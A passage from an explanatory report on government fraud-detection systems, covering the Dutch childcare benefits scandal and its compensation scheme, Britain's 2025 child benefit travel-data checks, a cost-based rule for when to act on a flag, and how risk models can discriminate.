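Still, the policy explains more of what went wrong. If the department had kept the software but obtained fortnightly pay records before calculating any debt, most of the debts would probably have been lawful and roughly correct, even with bad letters and a confusing website. If it had kept averaging but returned every case to staff, it would have raised far fewer debts, but those based only on averages would still have been unlawful.

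Averaging would have been a problem even if it had been legal. If Parliament had changed the law to allow it, as the Department of Social Services had said would be necessary, the person in the example would still have had to pay A$5,850 despite having claimed benefits correctly.

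## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits case?

Dutch courts upheld for years the rule behind some of the largest childcare benefit debts, whereas Robodebt had no valid legal basis. The rule made parents repay a whole year's benefit, which could exceed €10,000, if they had underpaid a bill or could not produce a document. Officials wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. The affair led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

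The Dutch tax agency used a discriminatory algorithm, which is the focus of many accounts of the case. The agency also investigated whole groups of parents by hand, kept a blacklist, refused payment plans and applied an extremely strict recovery rule.

### How a small error became a large debt

Childcare benefit reimburses parents for part of what they pay a childcare provider, with a higher share for people on low incomes. The tax agency's benefits division, Toeslagen, pays it monthly, based on the income and childcare that parents expect to have. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and pays or reclaims the difference. Other Dutch benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance, work the same way. The monthly payment is always an advance, and the right to it is not yet final, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains.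 A parent who gets a pay rise can therefore end up in debt without having done anything wrong.

That kind of debt is no larger than the overpayment, but the strict rule produced much larger ones. Parents had to prove they had paid the full cost of the childcare, including their own share. If they could not, the agency decided they had no right to any benefit and reclaimed all of it.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The state advances €9,000, and the parent should pay the other €1,000 but has proof of payment for only €800.

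debt under the all-or-nothing rule = €9,000

debt in proportion to the costs paid = 9,000 − 90% × 9,800 = €180

The strict rule makes the debt 50 times as large, whether the parent cheated, ran short of money or lost a receipt.

The agency believed that the law left it no choice but to reclaim the full amount, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, agreed. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the agency could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and could reclaim less than the full amount if reclaiming all of it would be disproportionate. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so a milder reading had been possible all along. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

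Dutch parents who appealed against the all-or-nothing rule were likely to lose, and each defeat gave officials another reason to apply the rule to everyone else. In Australia, by contrast, tribunals rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it anyway.

### Group investigations

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands briefly to claim benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action. The tax agency set up a team, known as CAF, to pursue intermediaries it suspected of helping people commit fraud, including some childminding agencies. Once the team suspected an agency, officials could stop its clients' benefits before examining each family's case.

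*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), a report by the National Ombudsman, describes one such investigation, which affected 232 families. The families had to send in a lot of paperwork, and the tax agency left many of them without money for months while it decided. The ombudsman recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the agency, had taken a similar view in an internal memo in March 2017, but her superiors did not act on it. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme.

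In 2019 an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the agency had been institutionally biased against these families, meaning that it had assumed fraud from the start. The compensation scheme still uses a version of the committee's test. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs of bias against an individual parent:

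- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- asking for too many documents
- carrying out a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask again when something was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Officials could do all of these things without a computer model.

### The risk model and nationality

From 2013 Toeslagen also used a risk classification model. The model learned from past claims that staff had found correct or incorrect, and gave new claims and changes a risk score. Staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported that about 583,000 households received childcare benefit, so the model could select almost any family using registered childcare for a check.

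One of its many indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to an official document on berthub.eu, this practice ended in July 2018. Residence status can affect a person's right to benefits, but an agency can check it directly. Nationality is a poor substitute for that check because most foreign residents are entitled to claim.

In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International concluded that the model discriminated by design. Amnesty also criticised its secrecy. The official who received a high-risk claim was not told why the score was high, and so had little basis for deciding that the model was wrong. Amnesty warned of a feedback loop too, because the model learned from the results of checks that its own scores had directed towards foreign parents.

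The data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the agency had broken data protection law in three ways, which members of the lower house discussed in parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The agency had kept records of second nationalities that it no longer needed, and in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud, and the authority called both uses discriminatory. The state secretary accepted the conclusions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021), and in December 2021 the authority fined the ministry €2.75 million.

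By then the model was out of use, though discrimination was not the initial reason. Toeslagen had stopped running it in November 2019 to free staff for a growing number of objections and complaints, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. Managers shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. They did not adopt the required assessment of its privacy risks until March 2021.

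### The blacklist and the fraud label

Staff across the tax agency also recorded suspicions of fraud in a database called FSV, which ran from 2013 to February 2020. It listed more than 270,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefit. People did not know they were listed, so they could not challenge an entry, and some stayed on the list after an investigation had cleared them. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the ministry another €3.7 million over FSV. The database caused harm without calculating anything, because it preserved unproven suspicions and passed them on to other officials.

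A separate label, "intent or gross negligence", determined how people had to repay. People with a benefit debt could normally ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. The agency refused this to people with the label, and would not help settle their other debts either. A parent could face the full €9,000 at once, with deductions from wages or other benefits if they could not pay. By the end of 2025 the state had also compensated about 4,800 people for wrongly applying the label to debts from other benefits, which covered rent, health insurance and child benefits.

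### What the parliamentary inquiries found

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report found that the tax agency had treated parents as a group and failed to separate fraud from mistakes, and that ministers had given parliament incomplete information. It also faulted parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the courts for upholding the harsh interpretation of that law. The government resigned four weeks later.

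A second committee, with more time and a broader task, examined decades of policy on fraud and public services. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), again criticised the government, parliament and the courts, and warned that something similar could happen again.

The second committee may not have seen all the relevant material. In 2026 it emerged that the finance ministry had not shared a "data vault" of sensitive documents and personal data with the committee. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that an independent investigation is under way. Palmen has promised to tell parents if the vault contains information relevant to them.

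### How much was the model to blame?

The strict rule probably explains most of the financial damage. If the model wrongly flagged 1,000 families in the same position as the parent in the example, they would owe €9 million in total under the all-or-nothing rule. With proportional recovery they would owe €180,000, and few would face ruin. Selecting families at random instead of using the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but 1,000 families with the same gap in their paperwork would still have owed €9 million.

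Parents can qualify as victims for benefits they received as far back as 2005, eight years before the model came into use, which also suggests that the model was not the only cause of the harm. In the group investigations, officials usually started with a childminding agency rather than with a family's score.

The agency's suspicion of parents made the rule more harmful. Even under the strict reading, officials could have eliminated many of the debts by phoning parents to ask for missing receipts, but officials who assumed fraud had little reason to call. The agency also denied payment plans to parents it had labelled as fraudsters, though these plans could have kept a wrong debt from causing a crisis.

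The model still harmed foreign parents. It exposed them to a higher risk of being checked by an agency that could ruin them over a receipt, and that is discrimination even when the check finds nothing. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints of racial discrimination against the benefits service, finding indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. Because these people chose to complain, the figures do not show how common discrimination was among all the families, and some of the rulings may not have depended on the model.

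The blame can't be divided exactly, because the criteria for recognising victims do not depend on how a family came to be checked, and the ministry points out that a single case often has several causes. The figure of 43,753 recognised parents is therefore not a count of the model's false positives, though people sometimes use it as one.

### Compensation

At the end of 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. The scheme also has a formula, which pays 25% of the amount the parent lost as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for every six months from the first bad news about the benefit until the decision on compensation. A parent who lost €6,000 and waited ten years would get €1,500 and €10,000 from these two parts. Adding the €6,000 itself brings the total to €17,500, so this parent would receive the €30,000 minimum.

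About 60% of recognised parents received €30,000 and the rest received more, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The average was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation. The compensation office first gave each application a quick test, then a full assessment in which parents could tell their story. About 14,740 parents, a third of everyone recognised, failed the quick test but qualified at the full assessment. Either the quick test missed many real victims, the full assessment was too generous, or both.

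These first payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, a small part of the €11.3 billion then budgeted up to 2028. The budget also covers parents' debts, further damage, the organisation's own costs, and payments to children and former partners. The office knew of 122,715 eligible children, who can each receive up to €10,000. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion.

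Claims by victims' children may grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one victim. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the judgment with the state secretary in parliamentary questions (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes the government's separate measures for victims' children whom the authorities placed in care.

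### The backlog in 2026

Nearly all the full assessments were complete, according to the September 2026 progress report (covering letter on 1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). The remaining work is mostly objections and claims for further damage, such as lost income or health problems. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage, and the ministry expects about 26,000.

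A committee used to assess these claims one by one, and at its pace would have needed at least another ten to twenty years. In January 2025 a commission led by Van Dam advised the government to use two simpler routes with fixed amounts for each kind of harm (letter to the Tweede Kamer, 2026). A third route, for complicated losses, opened in the summer of 2026.

| Route | What the parent does | Speed |
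|---|---|---|
| MijnHerstel, a government website | Enters the losses online and gets fixed amounts | An offer can come after a month |
| SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | Tells their story to a writer, whose account is the basis for an offer | About three times as long, plus a queue in some regions |
| Individual calculation | Provides evidence of the loss and its cause | Too new to judge |

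Four in five parents choose SGH, although it is slower. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month but must complete at least 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 deadline. In June it was handling about 7,250 claims, which would take two years at the current rate even if nobody else applied. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (September 2026), the MP Moinat cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claims.

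Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the scheme will probably miss the deadline and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Palmen does not want a postponement and still aims to finish by the end of 2027. Parents can ask a court to impose penalty payments when a decision is late. But in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive, because the compensation system could not handle the number of claims.

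Parents would understandably prefer to tell their story to a person after years of dealing with an agency that did not listen. The individual route may feel uncomfortably familiar, since they must again gather documents and show that the benefit problems caused their losses.

### Did 20,000 parents wrongly receive compensation?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from seven people closely involved in the assessments and from internal emails and memos. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored several warnings, and the generous approach to recognising victims delayed help for the real ones.

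If the figure is right, almost half of all recognitions were mistaken. At the minimum of €30,000 each, they would have cost at least €600 million, or about 5% of the total budget. The delays they cause may be more serious, because wrongly recognised parents can also claim for further damage, which puts them in the same queues as people who lost their homes.

Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute is about the agency's correspondence with parents, whose benefits it sometimes cut to zero when they did not respond. If the agency could not later show that it had written to a parent or investigated first, the assessors could treat this as a sign of bias. But the agency has a database of letters sent and received, which government auditors have since found reliable. The ministry has acknowledged that its failure to use the database may affect the lawfulness of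 the spending.

Palmen replies that the database shows only that the agency sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded, and that a parent may also qualify on other grounds. This is a fair objection to using the database alone to decide who was a victim, but it does not show that the 20,000 figure is wrong. NRC's sources knew the process well, but their estimate cannot replace a count of individual files.

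The scheme's safeguards also favour recognition. An independent committee reviews proposed rejections but not proposed recognitions, and in 2025 it disagreed with the compensation office in just over 3% of the cases it reviewed. Parents can object if they are awarded too little, but nobody has a reason to object to an overpayment. This was defensible in 2020, when the state had just spent years demanding impossible proof from innocent people. Wrongly rejecting a victim would have repeated that injustice, whereas paying someone who was not a victim mainly cost money.

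The choice looks worse when there are too few staff for the later stages. A quick first payment on generous terms makes sense if the payment is small and a proper assessment comes before any larger ones. The Dutch scheme instead made a large payment, debt relief and further claims all depend on one decision. It was also not especially fast. The full assessments took until the end of 2025.

The government will not reclaim any money or reassess the parents, because it promised them certainty and does not want more delay. Both are good reasons. But Palmen also argues that the only way to find out how many parents were wrongly recognised is to repeat every assessment, and an estimate would need only a random sample. Independent assessors could re-examine 400 files, with a guarantee that no parent would lose anything, and estimate the share to within about five percentage points. Some parents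 would refuse to tell their story again, and assessors would disagree about borderline cases, but the result would still be much better evidence than seven sources and a denial. It could also help the government decide how carefully to check the claims that are still waiting.

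## What does a wrong flag cost, and who pays?

Governments rarely measure how wrong flags harm the people flagged. Britain's 2025 child benefit checks are at least a partial exception, because the state auditor counted how many families lost their payments and how many of those families were eligible.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27 the rate is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the money for years. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC's older checks could not reliably find these parents.

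### Matching claims to flight records

HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which compared them with passenger details supplied by airlines. The Home Office then returned a list of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

The travel data had several known flaws. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the records include people who booked a flight and never took it. The match used only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did someone who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the Irish border. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to somebody else.

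The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board her plane because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Both lost their child benefit. HMRC asked for return tickets as evidence of residence, but people who had never left could not provide them.

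The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for an enquiry. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC therefore checked its own payroll tax records (PAYE) before contacting anyone, and dropped the case if the claimant still seemed to have a job in Britain. This removed 12% of the matches, but it could not clear people who were self-employed or out of work.

The pilot showed that travel data could identify ineligible claimants. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and eventually found 2,245 people ineligible. That is 61% of the enquiries and about 1.1% of the sample, which would be roughly 77,000 families nationwide.

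### 23,794 suspended payments

HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary staff instead. Managers thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. Staff had agreed the change at a workshop in May, without formally assessing the risks.

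Two other changes made things worse. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. And the Home Office match now covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and at first nobody noticed it. Some families came under suspicion over trips they had taken before the child was born.

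As in the pilot, HMRC stopped payments when it opened an enquiry, and then asked for evidence. By the end of October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office's figures for April 2026 compare the results with the pilot's. They count every match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
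| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Undecided | 0% | 3% |

In the first rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 14,156 families it later cleared. The missing payroll check accounts for 5,327 of these. HMRC would probably have stopped payments to most of the other 8,829 even with the check, because the check would not have cleared them. Stopping payments before asking questions therefore did more damage than moving the check, although moving the check got most of the attention.

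Moving the check also does not explain why the ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%, since both figures include the people the check cleared. HMRC thinks the share fell because, once the problems had emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If that is the whole explanation, about 3,800 ineligible people may have regained the benefit this way. But the longer search period could also have produced weaker matches, and the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed to the fall.

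The results were worst in Northern Ireland. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744 of them eligible, so nine in ten suspensions were wrong. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested the pilot had missed this because it included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But 140 cases are enough to reveal an error rate near 90% if someone looks at them separately. The payroll check may have kept the rate lower in the pilot.

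### Was it 4%, 40% or 72%?

The government published several very different figures for the same 23,794 cases.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 30 November 2025 | 1,019 people found ineligible, with 7,781 cases undecided |
| 72% | 31 December 2025 | 17,048 people reported as eligible |
| 40% | March 2026 | About 9,600 people found ineligible, before most reconsiderations |
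| 38% | April 2026 | 9,010 people found ineligible, with 507 reopened cases counted as undecided |
| 39% | 27 July 2026 | About 9,300 people found ineligible, after most reconsiderations |

The lowest figure comes from *Child Benefit*, a written answer by a Treasury minister (Tomlinson, 2025). The figure was accurate but came far too early to judge the scheme. Eligible people have a strong reason to reply quickly, while people who have moved abroad often don't reply at all. HMRC therefore closed most of the eligible cases in October and November, and most of the ineligible ones in January and February.

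The 72% is the share of people cleared, which is the opposite outcome. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave it as 71% in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Both figures were too high. HMRC later found that it had included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected number of people cleared by the end of December was about 12,800, or 54%.

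The last three figures differ mainly in how people who asked HMRC to reconsider are counted. Between March and July, the number of people found ineligible fell by about 300 as some of these requests succeeded.

The pilot's results changed in the same way. Tomlinson (2025) told Parliament in November that nearly three-quarters of the people HMRC had contacted in the pilot were not entitled to the money, but the final figure was 61%. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

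Even the final figures partly count people who did not reply, because HMRC ends their payments and records them as ineligible. Of the roughly 9,300 people recorded as ineligible, HMRC decided about 8,300 after December, and Marks had told the committee that the people whose cases were still open in December had not responded to letters or calls. A parent in Britain who stops receiving £27 a week will usually get in touch, so a lack of reply is decent evidence that the parent has left the country. It is weaker evidence if the parent is ill, has moved house or cannot cope with a 73-question form.

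### Who paid

HMRC paid eligible families everything it had withheld, so they were mostly left with losses that backdated payments do not cover. Some described financial trouble, stress, and having to hand over medical records and bank statements. HMRC cannot say how long families waited on average. It confirmed about 1,600 of them as eligible only in 2026, at least two months after stopping their payments.

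Before the expansion, HMRC had predicted that eligible families would face a "small additional administrational burden". Some of that burden also fell on schools and doctors, whose letters HMRC asked for, and on HMRC's own staff, who handled more than 22,500 calls.

HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each, or 23 pence for each of the 14,156 families. The total mostly reflects how few people made a successful claim, though HMRC has cited it, along with a low number of complaints, as evidence about claimants' experience. Parents who had already spent weeks proving where they lived may not have wanted to fill in another form for such a small payment.

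HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout. Before the rollout, it had projected that these and some smaller checks would save about £14 for every £1 spent over five years. That calculation includes government spending but not eligible families' losses. Moving the payroll check could look efficient because families bore much of the cost.

### When is a flag strong enough to act on?

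Whether to act on a flag depends on how likely it is to be right and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is irregular, *W* the cost of acting against someone who has done nothing wrong, and *M* the cost of leaving an irregular case alone. The expected costs are

cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *W*

cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which means when

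*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If acting against an innocent person does as much harm as missing a fraud, action is justified only when the probability of fraud is above 50%. If it does three times as much harm, the probability must be above 75%.

The rule also sets a limit on *W*, the cost of a wrong action, for any given *p*. When *p* is 38%, *W* must be less than 0.38 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.61, of *M*. The same calculation for other groups shows how much this limit depends on the quality of the flag.

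| Suspended claimants | Share ineligible | A wrong stop must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61% | 1.6 times a miss |
| First rollout | 38% | 0.61 of a miss |
| First rollout without the people the payroll check cleared | 49% | 0.95 of a miss |
| First rollout, Northern Ireland only | 10% | 0.11 of a miss |

HMRC similarly took the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot as confirmation that it should suspend payments immediately. But it then changed the process, so the pilot's figure no longer applied. According to The Detail, an internal report from mid-November 2025 still gave an expected ineligibility rate of about 64%.

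The definition of a miss matters just as much. HMRC's £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to a family of average size. If a miss costs £6,300, stopping payments at a 38% chance of ineligibility is justified as long as a wrong stop costs less than about £3,900. Few of the families can have lost that much, so HMRC seems to have been right to stop the payments.

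However, that compares stopping the payment with never checking. HMRC could instead have written to people first and stopped the money a month later if they did not reply. Waiting would then cost only the payments made during that month, or about £180 for four weeks' benefit to an ineligible family with two children. Immediate suspension would therefore be worthwhile only if a wrong stop cost less than about £110. Going without £180 for weeks, gathering four kinds of evidence and perhaps paying overdraft charges could easily cost a family more than that.

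If all 9,010 ineligible families had two children, paying them for four more weeks would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the estimated savings. HMRC could have recovered some of it later. In return, it could have avoided suspending payments to most of the 14,156 eligible families.

The rule treats a pound taken from a family as equal to a pound lost by the Treasury, although the family will usually miss it more. A government could count the family's losses double, which would raise the threshold. Satisfying the rule also does not make an unlawful action acceptable. Robodebt's debts would have been invalid even if most of them had been accurate.

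### Asking first

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. It again checks payroll records at the start, and the match includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the absence. People now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and those who do not reply get another month before it makes a decision. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four.

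These changes reduce the harm from wrong flags in two ways. An eligible family that answers in time has some paperwork to do, but its payments continue. And HMRC has better evidence when it does suspend a payment. About 10,000 cases from the first rollout were still open at the end of December, mostly because people had not replied. By July, HMRC had found roughly 84% of these people ineligible. At that rate, stopping payments would be justified even if wrongly stopping one did five times as much harm as missing an ineligible claim. The 84% is somewhat circular, because HMRC often based its finding on the lack of a reply, but these people also had months to object.

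HMRC suspended payments first because, according to its internal report, stopping the money would prompt people to get in touch. It probably does, but the new process still stops payments to people who ignore the letter, without stopping them for those who answer it.

The process can still go wrong. Advice groups warned that a month to reply is short because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. They also asked HMRC to let people say they had never travelled, and the new form has a declaration for people who did not travel as planned.

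Marks (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a letter of 2 September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible people, which Marks compared with 39% in the first rollout. The 49% in the table is a fairer comparison, because the payroll check now removes people before an enquiry opens. By that measure, the remaining flags are no more precise than before. The share could rise a lot as HMRC closes the cases of people who don't reply, as it did in the first rollout. The clearer improvement is that far fewer eligible people should lose money while HMRC checks.

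Marks also wrote that the scheme would save less than the £350 million estimated in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC wants to search further back in the travel records, with safeguards against opening enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began. A longer search period was one of the changes that caused problems in 2025, so HMRC would do well to test it on a random sample first and check the results for Northern Ireland separately.

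### The case for strict checks

Missed fraud also harms honest taxpayers, including those on low incomes, though these victims are harder to identify. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2025–26, or 2% of spending. If a family moves abroad when a child is one and nobody notices until the child is 16, the payments would total about £21,000 at current rates.

Targeted checks also compare well with asking all 6.9 million families to confirm every year that they still live in Britain. Annual confirmation would treat everyone alike, but it would put a small burden on millions of people to find the tens of thousands who have left, and some eligible parents would lose their benefit because they missed the letter. The travel data let HMRC leave more than 99% of families alone. The National Audit Office concluded that the experience should not deter HMRC from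 trying new ways to find fraud.

Weak checks can be expensive. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that American unemployment programmes lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of what they paid out. States were under pressure to pay people quickly, and one large new programme at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits.

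In these cases, asking first and paying in the meantime would have been a bad policy. Someone using a stolen identity may only want to collect a month's payments and disappear, and the government is unlikely to get the money back. *M* is then nearly the full value of the claim, which justifies checking identity before the first payment even if fairly few applicants are dishonest. But *W* is high too, because an honest applicant who has just lost a job may have nothing else to live on. For both reasons, a quick identity check is much better than a long freeze.

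Child Benefit is different because HMRC usually has a known claimant, an address and a payment that continues for years. Taking an extra month to stop a wrong claim costs little compared with what stopping it saves. Such a programme can therefore combine strict detection with a mild first response, and HMRC can flag more people if it sends them only a short letter at first.

### An audit, a delayed tender or a ban

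The same rule explains why a weak red flag may be good enough in procurement. Suppose a corrupt contract would cost the public €100,000 in inflated prices (all figures in this example are hypothetical).

| Response to the flag | Cost if the flag is wrong | Who pays | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor reads the file | €2,000 | The audit office | 2% |
| The buyer delays the tender | €25,000 | The buyer, the bidders and the people waiting for the work | 20% |
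| The government bans the firm from bidding | €900,000 | The firm and its workers | 90% |

(An audit costs the same whether the flag is right or wrong, so its threshold is strictly 2,000 ÷ 100,000, which is also 2%.)

The imaginary procurement tool described earlier had a precision of 14%. That is enough to justify an audit, but not enough to delay a tender, and nowhere near enough to ban a company from bidding (debarment). If the auditor then finds that two supposed rivals prepared their bids on the same computer, the probability of collusion may rise enough to justify delaying the tender.

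These thresholds change with the facts. If a ban saved another €300,000 by stopping a corrupt firm from cheating on later contracts, the threshold for a ban would fall from 90% to about 69%. A delay could do little harm if the buyer is ordering office chairs, but serious harm if a hospital is waiting for oxygen. If the buyer is about to sign a contract that will be hard to cancel, a short delay may be more useful than an audit that finishes too late.

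Firms can often withstand a wrong flag better than families can. A large construction company has lawyers, savings and other customers, and if delays are common it can raise its bids to cover them, at taxpayers' expense. A family on Universal Credit has none of these protections. But a small cleaning company with one public client may not survive a suspended contract, and its employees could then need benefits.

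## Can a model choose whom to investigate without discriminating?

A model can leave out nationality, sex and age and still wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Amsterdam found this with a welfare model that had fairness as one of its main aims. After the city corrected the model, the wrong flags seemed to shift to other people. Whether any model can avoid discrimination also depends on what equal treatment means, and several reasonable definitions conflict.

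### How bias gets in

Most of these models learn from past investigations, so their labels, like those in procurement, depend partly on whom investigators chose to check. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, 10% of whom have irregular claims. If officials check 200 people in the first group and 400 in the second, they will find about 20 and 40 irregular claims respectively. A model that treats everyone who wasn't checked as clean will learn that the second group is twice as risky. Training only on the people officials checked avoids this error, since the rate among them is 10% in both groups. But it doesn't help if officials judged the same paperwork more harshly in one group.

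Bias can also enter through a proxy, a feature that partly reveals something the model is not supposed to use. The Dutch childcare model used nationality directly, but a person's language skills or postal code can reveal much of the same information. Proxies can also reveal disability. The score used by CNAF, the French family benefits agency, went up for people who worked while receiving a disability allowance.

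The choice of what to predict also affects whom a model selects. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race, yet Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. An important cause was that it audited Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, more often than other claimants. In the researchers' simulations, selecting returns to minimise the number of audits that found nothing led to more audits of Black claimants, and so did looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, but selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax did not.

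Avoiding fruitless audits amounts to maximising precision, and a tool can become more precise while its flags fall more heavily on one group. Later in 2023 the tax agency said that its own early findings also pointed to a racial gap, and that it would substantially reduce audits of these claimants.

### Two measures of fairness

Fairness can mean equal flag rates, where the model flags the same share of each group, or equal wrongful-flag rates, where it flags the same share of each group's legitimate claimants. These measures conflict when the groups have different rates of illegitimate claims.

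Suppose 10% of claims in group A are irregular and 30% in group B. A tool flags 80% of the irregular claims and 10% of the legitimate ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irregular claims | 100 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 70 |
| Flag rate | 17% | 31% |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 10% | 10% |

An honest person has the same chance of a wrong flag in either group, but the tool flags people in group B almost twice as often. To equalise the flag rates, the agency could flag only the 170 highest-scoring people in group B. If 149 of those flags were correct and 21 were wrong, the wrongful-flag rate in group B would fall to 21 ÷ 700, or 3%. An honest person in group A would then be more than three times as likely to face a wrong flag as an honest person in group B. The agency would also miss 91 more irregular claims.

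In the notation used earlier for precision, where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of irregular claims the tool catches and *f* the share of legitimate claims it flags,

flag rate = *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, the flag rates differ by (*s* − *f*) times the difference in base rates. Here that is 0.7 × 20, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *s* equals *f*, which would make the tool no better than picking people at random. An agency could satisfy both measures by letting *s* differ, but in this example that would mean catching only a third of the irregular claims in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

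Equal wrongful-flag rates seem fairer to an honest individual, but they depend on officials' decisions about which flags were wrong. If group B's base rate is 30% only because officials judge its members more harshly, some of the 240 "correct" flags are really wrong, and the wrongful-flag rate omits them. Flag rates are easier to trust because anyone can calculate them without deciding who was honest.

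### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the full account.

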